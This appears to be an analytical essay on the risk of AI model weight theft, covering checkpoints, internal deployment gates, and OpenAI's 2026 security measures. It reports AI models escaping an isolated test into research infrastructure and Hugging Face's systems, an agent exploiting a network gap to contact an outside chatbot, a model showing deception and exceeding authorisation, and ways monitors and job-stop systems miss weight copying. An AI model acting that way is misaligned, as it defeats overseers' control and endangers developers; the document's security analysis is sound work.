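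A rough calculation shows that the theft rate could be high even if no thefts are publicly known. Five leading laboratories over three years make 15 laboratory-years. If every theft became public, a rate of 20 per cent a year at each laboratory would still produce no known thefts with a probability of about 5 per cent, or exp(−0.2 × 15). If only one theft in ten became public, the probability would be the same at a rate of two thefts a year at each laboratory. The absence of known thefts is therefore compatible with a rate close to zero and with one far above any in the worked example.

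The three known leaks all happened after release, but they are similarly weak evidence about timing. If half of all thefts happened before release and every theft were equally likely to become known, three known cases would all come from after release one time in eight. Thefts before release are probably harder to detect, because fewer outsiders know the model well enough to recognise a copy, so a record with no early thefts is roughly what we would expect whether they are common or rare.

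Direct assessments of the companies' defences may be more informative. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 on security reviews of both companies. The reviews placed them at or just below the third of RAND's five levels and described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers. The article mentions no theft and does not compare research clusters with public services. But a model's release probably matters least for state attackers, so if they have a high chance of stealing a released model, they are likely to have a high chance of stealing a checkpoint too.

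## What a thief gains from a half-trained model

A checkpoint's value to a thief depends on how far training has progressed. Weights from the first hours of a run produce gibberish, and by the last hours they are the finished model. Somewhere in between, a checkpoint becomes more useful to a thief than the models anyone can download for free. For many purposes this seems to happen late in the run, although a thief who can finish the training may benefit from an earlier copy.

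### Why a training run leaves so many copies

Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Thousands of chips work in step, so a fault in one can stop the whole run and erase everything the model has learned since the last save. In 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pre-training for its largest Llama 3 model, or nearly eight a day.

The infrastructure company Lablup cites that figure in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), its study of a more recent run. This run produced Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on a cluster of 504 chips in late 2025. Engineers choose how often to save by balancing the time each save takes against the work a failure would destroy. A standard formula puts the best interval at

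√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

Saving Solar Open took about 18 seconds during pre-training, and the run failed about every 56 hours, so saving every 45 minutes would have been most efficient. The actual interval was about 2 hours and 14 minutes, so the most efficient schedule would have produced three times as many files. Larger clusters fail more often, which makes the most efficient interval shorter. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every half hour. If saves still took 18 seconds, the most efficient interval there would be about four minutes.

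Training can also go wrong when the hardware is working. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training six open models, the largest with 379 billion weights. During that model's pre-training, the prediction error sometimes jumped, and 40 times the team had to go back further than the latest checkpoint. In one case, repeated restarts from the same checkpoint hit the same fault about 40 steps later. The team got past it only by going back another 3,500 steps, which would have been impossible for a developer that kept just its newest checkpoint.

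Checkpoints are also useful for research and testing. The K2 team averaged four late checkpoints of its largest model to get a better starting point for the next stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company generally tests several snapshots from training before judging whether a model is dangerous.

### How large the files are and where they go

Developers usually store finished weights at two bytes each, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes.

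A file from which training can restart is several times larger. It normally contains a more precise copy of the weights, at four bytes each, and the optimiser state, which consists of two running averages per weight that the software uses to decide how far to adjust it. Each average takes another four bytes, so the total is 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for a trillion weights. Real files are close to this size. Solar Open's checkpoints were about 1,295 gigabytes, or 12.7 bytes per weight. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose checkpoints were about 33 gigabytes, or 13 bytes per weight.

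If a developer saved a trillion-weight model every hour for 90 days, it would create 2,160 snapshots.

| What the developer saves | One snapshot | All 2,160 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 TB | 4,320 TB |
| Full restart file | 12 TB | 25,920 TB |

Solar Open's storage system could hold about 2,250 terabytes, enough for fewer than 190 of these restart files. Developers therefore have a financial reason to delete most of them, but the number they delete varies. Lablup detected 523 saves in 55 days, during which the data in storage grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mainly because of checkpoints. The project probably kept more than half of them for at least that long. The K2 team saved about every 250 steps and usually kept one checkpoint per 5,000. Over 450,000 steps of pre-training, that is at least 1,800 saves and about 90 long-term copies. The Allen Institute for AI, which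 publishes its models' development history, saves at least every 1,000 steps and has released 267 checkpoints of a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

Copies also leave the training cluster. The K2 team scheduled uploads of completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage in case the cluster's file system failed. The Agaram project copied its newest checkpoint from a rented machine about every two hours and archived some on a local disk. Both projects are open and have little reason to hide their weights. Leading closed developers publish much less about their storage, but they face the same hardware failures, so they need backups too.

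A thief can ignore most of a restart file. The K2 team discarded the optimiser state halfway through pre-training and successfully continued from the weights alone, so even a thief who wants to train the model further needs only about a sixth of the file. Transfers of that size are normal inside a cluster. When Solar Open's training restarted, its machines read from shared storage at about 150 gigabytes a second, fast enough to read 2 terabytes in under 15 seconds. An alarm for unusually large transfers is therefore most useful where data leaves the cluster, though it must still distinguish a theft from a scheduled backup.

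### When a checkpoint beats a free download

A thief gains only if the stolen model, after any further training the thief can give it, is better than the best free model. *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. A checkpoint of a leading closed model has to make up most of that gap before it is useful to a hacker.

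K2-Horizon shows how late in training this can happen. After pre-training, the team ran four shorter mid-training stages, which used more carefully selected data and taught the model to handle longer texts. The team tested the largest model after each stage and compared its scores with those of four fully trained open models.

| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 | Four finished open models |
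|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 89.7–92.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 81.6–87.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 81.3 | 89.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 85.8–91.8 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 85.8 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 91.2–96.4 |

The first of these stages took up 95 per cent of the model's steps before post-training. The model's general knowledge hardly changed after that, but in science it did not match even the weakest of the four open models until the final stage, which took up about 1 per cent of the steps. A thief who wanted help with advanced science would have gained nothing by stealing the model before then. A model that will end up far ahead of the open ones would pass them earlier in training.

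Raw scores may understate what a competent thief could do with a checkpoint, because a little further training can bring out abilities the model does not yet show. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open mathematics and search model by its developers, tested this by briefly fine-tuning checkpoints from different points in the run on the same data. After fine-tuning, a checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 36 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, and one from the end of mid-training scored 74 per cent. Scores on general knowledge rose from 44 to 73 per cent. The last checkpoint got three passes through the data and the others two, which slightly favours it, but the difference is still large enough to suggest that brief fine-tuning cannot replace the later stages.

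A checkpoint from halfway through a run is also worse than a model whose developer planned to stop there. *EvoLM* (2025) compared small models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and found the checkpoints consistently worse. Developers usually gradually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run so that the weights settle, and an intermediate checkpoint misses this step. The K2 team found that averaging several late checkpoints can provide part of the benefit, so a stored series may be more useful to a thief than any single file in it.

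Simple skills appear much earlier in training than difficult ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which skills emerge, using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. Its researchers chose that period because they expected most simple skills to emerge then. By comparison, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. Simple skills are worth nothing to a thief because every free model has them.

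Google DeepMind's researchers similarly wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that developers should in principle protect every stage of a model, but that thieves' most immediate target is probably the weights after post-training. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee adds that a thief has reason to wait, because a developer that discovers a theft will tighten its security and the thief may get only one chance. He thinks an unreleased model is most worth stealing if it greatly speeds up AI research.

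If only checkpoints from the last month of training are worth stealing, training's contribution to the earlier calculation of risk before release falls from 0.010 to about 0.003. The contribution from internal use stays at 0.015, because the model is complete by then. There is still reason to secure the cluster from the start, because an intruder could get in early and wait for the finished model.

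### How reinforcement learning changes the value

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, developers have used this method much more heavily in post-training. Models now gain a larger share of their ability after pre-training, so an early checkpoint is a worse substitute for the finished model and a late one is more valuable.

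According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 because it offered better returns than more pre-training. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports second-hand in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that the coding company Cursor used more computing power for reinforcement learning on one of its models than had gone into pre-training the base model. The trend may continue, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from curves fitted to a set of training runs that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning rises as total computing power increases.

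Whether a thief can complete the training depends on who the thief is. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), using thousands of chips in a single run. That is a small sum for a state or a rival laboratory, but it covers only computing. A thief would also need suitable tasks, reliable graders and people who know how to run the process. Most criminal groups lack all of these, so an early checkpoint is close to worthless to them. A laboratory that already post-trains its own models could do the work fairly quickly. Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days.

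Such a laboratory might also benefit from a stolen base model, the product of pre-training, for a long time. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvements from post-training alone. If so, a thief who took that base model in 2024 would still have had the foundation of OpenAI's best model more than a year later, though not the post-training that improved it. The thief would also have benefited from research that isn't included in the price of the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* attributes most of developers' research computing to other work, such as experiments, and a base model already incorporates the results of the successful ones.

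Heavier reinforcement learning also increases the number of copies of the weights. The model has to run on many machines at once to attempt tasks, and each group of machines needs a copy of the current weights. At Xiaomi, these attempts used 44 per cent of the computing for reinforcement learning, about as much as updating the weights. The weights are therefore spread most widely within the training cluster at about the time they become most valuable.

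### Base models and helpful-only versions

Someone who steals a model before release may also get one with fewer restrictions. Developers add most refusals during post-training, so a base model often refuses little. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, found that refusal behaviour was stable within model families and concluded that it depends mainly on post-training, not on architecture.

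Some base models do refuse harmful requests, however. Three tested in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) refused between 29.5 and 97.5 per cent of direct harmful requests, perhaps because their training data already included examples of safe behaviour. Developers can also deliberately add safety training at this stage, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that it made base models safer before any fine-tuning. This gives a stolen base model some protection against misuse, but a determined thief can probably undo it.

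A helpful-only version is more useful to a thief, because it can have nearly all the finished model's abilities. Anthropic's system card describes a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 that "does not include any safeguards". The finished model refused to run political influence campaigns, so Anthropic tested the helpful-only version to find out whether the model was capable of it. That version fell well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own.

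A skilled thief could strip the safeguards from the released model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, so a helpful-only copy mainly saves time and expertise. That saving matters more if the thief publishes the model or passes it on to people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves.

Helpful-only versions should also be among the easier to protect. Only a few testers need them, no customer depends on them, and a developer could delete the files after testing and recreate them later from another checkpoint. A developer that did this would have to pay for the extra training each time and could not immediately repeat an old test if someone questioned the result.

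### Rules for protecting, keeping and testing checkpoints

A developer can protect all the checkpoints of a large run equally or match each one's protection to its measured ability, as company thresholds do for whole models. Matching protection to ability has little benefit within a single run, because the same cluster writes every checkpoint to the same storage. Moving to a more secure cluster partway through would interrupt training and leave the earlier files behind. It is simpler to give the whole run the security that the finished model is likely to need. However, this means months of strict access rules while most of the files are of little use to anyone else. The rules would also slow down engineers who have to step in when training goes wrong, as the K2 team repeatedly did.

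Measured ability is a better guide to which runs need this treatment and which old checkpoints can later move to cheaper storage. But the developer should judge a base checkpoint by what a rival laboratory could turn it into, which is much harder to measure than its current scores.

A developer can limit how many checkpoints it keeps at little cost, up to a point. The largest K2-Horizon model was never rolled back more than 4,217 steps, so the latest 17 or so saves would nearly always have been enough. One of the smaller models was once rolled back 22,124 steps, or almost 90 saves. If a developer of the largest model kept only one old checkpoint per 5,000 steps, a rollback could force it to repeat up to 5,000 extra steps, about 1 per cent of pre-training. In a run that cost $100 million, this would waste about $1 million. Deleting old checkpoints also destroys the evidence outside investigators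 would need to find out when a model acquired a dangerous ability.

Deleting old checkpoints improves security less than the number of deleted files suggests, because a thief wants the latest checkpoint, which the developer has to keep. Limiting where checkpoints are stored probably helps more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few physical locations during both training and deployment, with security that another party can check. A developer would then have to give up some off-site backups, or move them to equally secure facilities, and accept a greater risk of losing the run in an accident.

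A rule that required evenly spaced tests during a training run would largely miss the most important period, near the end. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints for the open model OLMo 3 that show a first stage of about 1.41 million steps, followed by two stages of roughly 48,000 and 12,000. Of ten tests spaced evenly over these steps, nine would fall in the first stage and one at the very end of the last. A better rule would require tests at the end of pre-training, after each stage of mid-training and several times during reinforcement learning.

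Testing a single checkpoint can also give the wrong answer. One of the smaller K2-Horizon models lost about 28 percentage points on a knowledge test at one checkpoint and recovered by the next one the team evaluated, with no matching spike in its training error. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that in some very small Pythia models, the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared almost entirely between two published checkpoints. A sign inside the network appeared earlier, but nobody has shown that similar signs can predict dangerous abilities in leading models. Developers should therefore test neighbouring checkpoints and act on the highest score, which multiplies the number of tests. They also need to fine-tune early checkpoints briefly to test them fairly, and every fine-tuned copy is another model to protect. Trials with human participants are too slow to repeat at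 each checkpoint, so most of the tests would have to be automated.

Any such rule also has to cover models derived from a checkpoint, including compressed copies, which are the easiest to steal. The K2 team trained five specialist versions of its largest model and merged them into one. It also published 23 compressed builds across its six models. At about half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model shrinks from 2 terabytes to roughly half a terabyte, so a thief limited to one megabyte a second could copy it in about six days instead of 23.

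To count every derived model, a developer has to record what each experiment started from, who can access the result and when it is deleted. Software can do much of this automatically, but researchers who make dozens of variants a week would still notice the extra work. A developer could reasonably exempt small files that only modify a larger model, because they are useless without it. The exemption should not apply if anyone can download the larger model, because a thief would then need to steal only the small file.

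## What a gate on internal use can and cannot do

A developer's staff usually start using a new model before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that this stage, internal deployment, needs its own rules. A company can also gate this stage by keeping staff from using a model until it has passed certain tests and the right safeguards are in place. This gate comes earlier than a release gate, so it can limit more of the model's exposure to theft, but it still comes after training has put checkpoints on disk.

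Internal deployment can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and kept a speech model called Voice Engine to itself for more than a year.

### What changes when staff start using a model

A developer that offers a model to its staff copies the weights to inference servers and connects those servers to the company's everyday tools. The engineers who maintain the servers can then reach the weights, and so can some of the software running on the servers. A developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet, but isolating a service that employees use throughout the company is much harder.

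Employees also get accounts that can send questions to the model but should not give access to the weight files. A thief who steals the password to one can use the model until the company cuts off access, roughly as the outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April could. More accounts therefore increase the risk of misuse more than the risk of theft. They increase the risk of theft mainly if a flaw in the service lets an intruder get from the chat window to the server behind it.

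The biggest change is that the model starts to act inside the company. At this stage, OpenAI's models can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task, often has the permissions of the person who starts it. If an engineer who can read the weight files starts an agent from her own account, the agent can probably read them too. An outsider could then try to steer the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it will read (prompt injection).

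A dishonest employee could also use an agent to steal a model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of an insider who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what internal models were allowed to do. They warned that, unless developers set limits, models might be able to read and change their own weights. OpenAI later confirmed that its internal models had access to code and infrastructure, but did not mention weights. A developer can prevent models from reading or changing their weights by giving agents separate accounts with narrow permissions. This is easier to arrange before staff rely on the agents, so the start of internal use is a sensible time to check those permissions.

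### Apollo Research's case for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* is a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its starting point is that the most advanced models exist first inside the companies that build them. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer if used for that research than if sold, and selling it would give competitors access. Companies might therefore keep their best models to themselves for longer, possibly for as long as the models are in use. Because public attention concentrates on release, the most capable models could receive the least scrutiny.

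Companies also have less reason to add safeguards for internal use, because they make products safe partly to protect their reputation with customers. Researchers routinely experiment with base models and helpful-only models, so an internal tool could end up running on one. Some companies may let employees fine-tune a base model, which creates versions that are hard to track.

The prediction that companies will keep their best models to themselves has held up only partly. OpenAI was preparing to sell its Astra model less than four weeks after tightening the rules for its internal use, so paying customers are still a strong incentive to release models. But the main model in that summer's most serious incident was one that OpenAI never planned to release. The case for governing internal use does not depend on the prediction, since a good deal can go wrong during six months of use by staff.

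Stix and colleagues make five recommendations:

- companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) before it begins
- they should set rules for who may use a model and for what, with several tiers of access
- a dedicated team should supervise internal deployment, with a board above it
- companies should share key information with cleared staff and government agencies
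- companies and governments should prepare joint emergency plans

The access tiers are the most relevant to theft. A developer can open a model to the whole company, to selected teams, or to a few people such as its leaders. Limiting access leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer people to bribe, but also fewer people who know what the model is doing and could raise the alarm. Stix and colleagues warn that giving access only to leaders would leave almost no meaningful oversight. A developer can avoid some of this conflict by letting many people query a model but very few access its files.

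The primer concentrates on the risks of losing control of a scheming model and of a small group using a powerful model to accumulate power unnoticed. Its footnotes list the theft of weights by foreign states or competitors among the important threats it does not address. Its reasons for a gate on internal use would therefore hold even if nobody ever tried to steal a model, but it does not show how often thieves succeed at this stage or how much a gate would reduce theft.

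### What the gate limits

If a model fails an internal gate, the developer keeps it on the research cluster and does not connect it to the company's tools.

| Source of risk | Effect of refusing internal use |
|---|---|
| Copies on servers for staff | The developer does not create them |
| Misuse by staff | Only researchers and testers can still use the model |
| Agents working in company systems | The model acts only in isolated tests |
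| Checkpoints, variants and backups | None |
| A copy that somebody has already stolen | None |

The theft rates assumed earlier (4 per cent a year in training, 6 per cent in internal use and 2 per cent in storage) give a rough estimate of how much a gate on internal use could reduce the risk. A developer that trains a model for three months and then uses it internally for three and a quarter years has an 18.5 per cent chance of having it stolen. If the developer stores the model for that time instead, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from storage, which the gate does not affect.

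Permanently refusing internal use is an extreme choice, because a developer gets nothing from a model that it neither uses nor sells. The developer is more likely to delay use while engineers improve the defences. If it then uses the model for as long as it had planned, the delay slightly increases the total risk of theft, because the files spend extra time in storage. If the risk in storage is 2 per cent a year, a one-month delay adds about 0.17 percentage points. But if the month's work cuts the risk during internal use from 6 to 5 per cent a year, the risk over three months of use falls by about 0.25 points, which more than offsets the increase. A delay with no such improvement would only give thieves more time to steal the model.

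The gate also doesn't protect a model before staff ask to use it. If a developer first considers the security of the model's files at that point, it will already have stored them under whatever protection the research cluster had. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Astra in the summer of 2026.

### How OpenAI raised the bar for Astra

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated internal test and into parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. There is no public sign that the models took any weights, but the incident matters for weight security because it came from inside the company, before any release decision.

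Astra was not involved, but its own test results came soon afterwards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It said it was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated testing environments, and limits on network and tool access. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

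Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI had told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

#### The weights already existed

OpenAI had to have Astra's weights before it could test the model or pause work that involved it. It had also used the model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter from that summer, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions ten mathematical results that OpenAI had published and attributed to Astra, then still an internal model.

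OpenAI has not said when it saved Astra's first checkpoint or how it protected the files before August. Its ordinary protections for unreleased weights may have been good, but the company evidently thought a model this capable needed more. For some weeks or months, then, Astra was less well protected than OpenAI later decided it should be. The new measures could only make later thefts harder, though nobody has reported an earlier one.

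OpenAI gave no details of the extra encryption. Encryption protects a stored file from a thief who doesn't have the key, so it suits backups and old checkpoints. It does less for a copy in use, because chips normally run the model on decrypted weights. A thief who controls a running server may be able to read the weights from memory, so limiting who can reach those servers matters as much as encryption.

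#### A partial pause

The pause applied to particular workloads, such as training or test runs, rather than to the whole model. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new standard, while "a significant number of workloads" remained on hold until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

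The Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra both led to these measures. After the incident, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. The Astra finding led to further requirements. In a briefing reported by Fortune (2026), the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

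Some of the changes should also hinder thieves. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning permissions that people and programs hold even when they don't need them. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

Because some training continued, OpenAI could keep producing new Astra checkpoints during the pause. These checkpoints at least started out under the stricter rules. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

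#### The two routes to harm

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It named two "pathways" to severe cyber harm that its safeguards had to cover during development and before release. These were misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and they did not include theft.

Theft arguably comes under malicious use, since a thief may well use the model for attacks. But the safeguards OpenAI described against malicious use would hardly affect a thief who has the weights. They included training Astra to refuse harmful requests, automatic filters, and closer scrutiny of risky accounts. In tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

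The omission does not show that OpenAI neglected theft. Its August announcement listed weight protection among the new measures, and its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, "irrespective of deployment plans". In the September post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, but the results it published were about misuse and misbehaviour. The post gives outsiders no way to judge how well OpenAI was protecting the weights.

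OpenAI released Astra gradually, first giving access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers that included the American government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). This reduced the number of people who could misuse those abilities through OpenAI's service, but had little effect on the risk that someone would steal the weights from OpenAI.

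### Reviews between the stages

By the autumn OpenAI was moving its checks closer to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that an activity's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use such cases.

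On 18 November, OpenAI described how its models move from research to deployment. The company first trains and tests a model in isolated environments, then deploys it internally, and finally releases it externally. Before each move, it reviews both the model and the safeguards.

OpenAI's review before internal use includes tests of whether a model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also replays records of real work from its internal coding assistant to see how the new model would have acted. Staff then get the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that customers get, which partly addresses Apollo's concern about weaker safeguards inside companies. During use, OpenAI monitors everything the model does, especially for attempts to take data out of the company or send confidential information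 to unauthorised destinations.

Such monitoring could catch an AI agent that tried to move weight files. It would be less likely to catch a person who copied them by ordinary means, because that person would not need to use a model.

#### Stopping a model and stopping a copy

The same limit applies to Control Room, a system for halting research jobs that OpenAI announced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Control Room gives the job an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks this number before producing any output. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room rejects the number, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request.

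This gives OpenAI a gate inside the research stage, well before staff use a model in their daily work. But the gate only controls running the model. A person who copies a checkpoint from storage does not request any output from the model, so Control Room has nothing to reject. Even if an agent were carrying out the theft, stopping its output would prevent further commands but might not interrupt a file transfer already under way. OpenAI would need separate controls on its storage and outgoing traffic.

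An incident on 20 September shows why the speed of outgoing traffic matters. An agent in training found a gap in the network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

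The agent had only limited internet access, and nothing suggests that it sent out weights. A thief with the same two and a half hours could copy about nine gigabytes at one megabyte a second, which is less than half a per cent of a two-terabyte model. At one gigabyte a second, the thief could copy the whole model in 33 minutes. A response time of a few hours is therefore adequate against theft only if the developer strictly limits how fast data can leave.

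### Whether strict gates slow safety work

Tighter rules on internal use also hinder the people trying to make models safe. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until the company had brought its training runs up to the new standard, however long that took, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

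Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI let a limited number of staff use. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. It later restored internal access with better safeguards, according to Transformer. If a strict gate had kept staff from using the model, OpenAI might have discovered these failures later, perhaps when customers were already using it.

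Better tests would reduce this problem but probably not remove it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, which surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models but less reliable for predicting how a particular model would behave.

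The objection is strong against a gate that bans all internal use until a model is shown to be safe, because some of the evidence has to come from use. It is much weaker if the gate widens access in steps. A developer can begin with a small team and isolated systems, and give the model access to source code and infrastructure only after that has gone well. OpenAI's long-task model had only a limited group of users when the failures appeared. A developer can also choose which work goes first, as OpenAI did in August when it gave priority to safety and alignment work while moving its workloads to more secure environments.

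Strict limits on access to the weight files hinder some safety researchers the most. Most employees need only a model's answers, so a developer can lock them out of the files with little disruption to their work. But some safety researchers study what happens inside the network and need much deeper access. A developer could give these researchers secured machines on which they can examine a model but not copy it elsewhere, though this would still make experiments slower and more awkward.

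#### Access for outside assessors

Outside oversight has a similar drawback. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and documents. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and report on topics including internal deployment, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

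Critics complained that this was far less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

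The risk of theft justifies some caution over checkpoints, because each additional person who can copy one might steal it or be blackmailed. It is a poor reason to restrict interviews and Slack, which add almost nothing to the risk of weight theft. They could expose trade secrets, including training methods that thieves also want, but they do not give anyone a copy of the model. Yet the agreements restrict interviews and Slack while letting assessors have checkpoints, the most sensitive material for weight theft.

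## Models that are withheld, shelved or retired

Developers seldom say what happens to a model's weights when they decide not to release it or stop offering it. In most recent cases with any public information, they seem to have kept the weights, so a thief could still take them. How much this matters depends on how long the weights remain worth stealing, and sceptics argue that weights lose most of their value within months.

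### What became of four models

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wants development to be safe in any case but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI kept the model from customers for reasons unrelated to how well it guards its files.

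OpenAI still plans to build future GPT-6 models on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI would investigate what had made the model's behaviour worse, which is hard to do without the post-trained version. OpenAI has therefore almost certainly kept the base weights and probably the finished ones too. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, may be built on the same base model, but the September reports are too early to confirm this. A base model still in use is more exposed than an archived one, because researchers keep copying it to start new experiments.

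The unnamed internal model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was never a candidate for release. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a research prototype and said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had deactivated the model. OpenAI did not mention deleting it, and had some reason to keep it, since METR and Redwood Research were about to assess how the models had behaved. Encryption also protects the stored file from thieves, which an ordinary decision to withhold a model does not. No public information shows whether OpenAI used the prototype to train other models.

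Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes as a restricted release. The restriction limited who could query the model, although some outsiders reached it by guessing its web address. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model as deprecated since 9 June, meaning the company intends to withdraw it, and repeats a promise to preserve model weights long term. The weights will probably exist for many years after the model's two months as a current product. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it used Mythos Preview to train later models.

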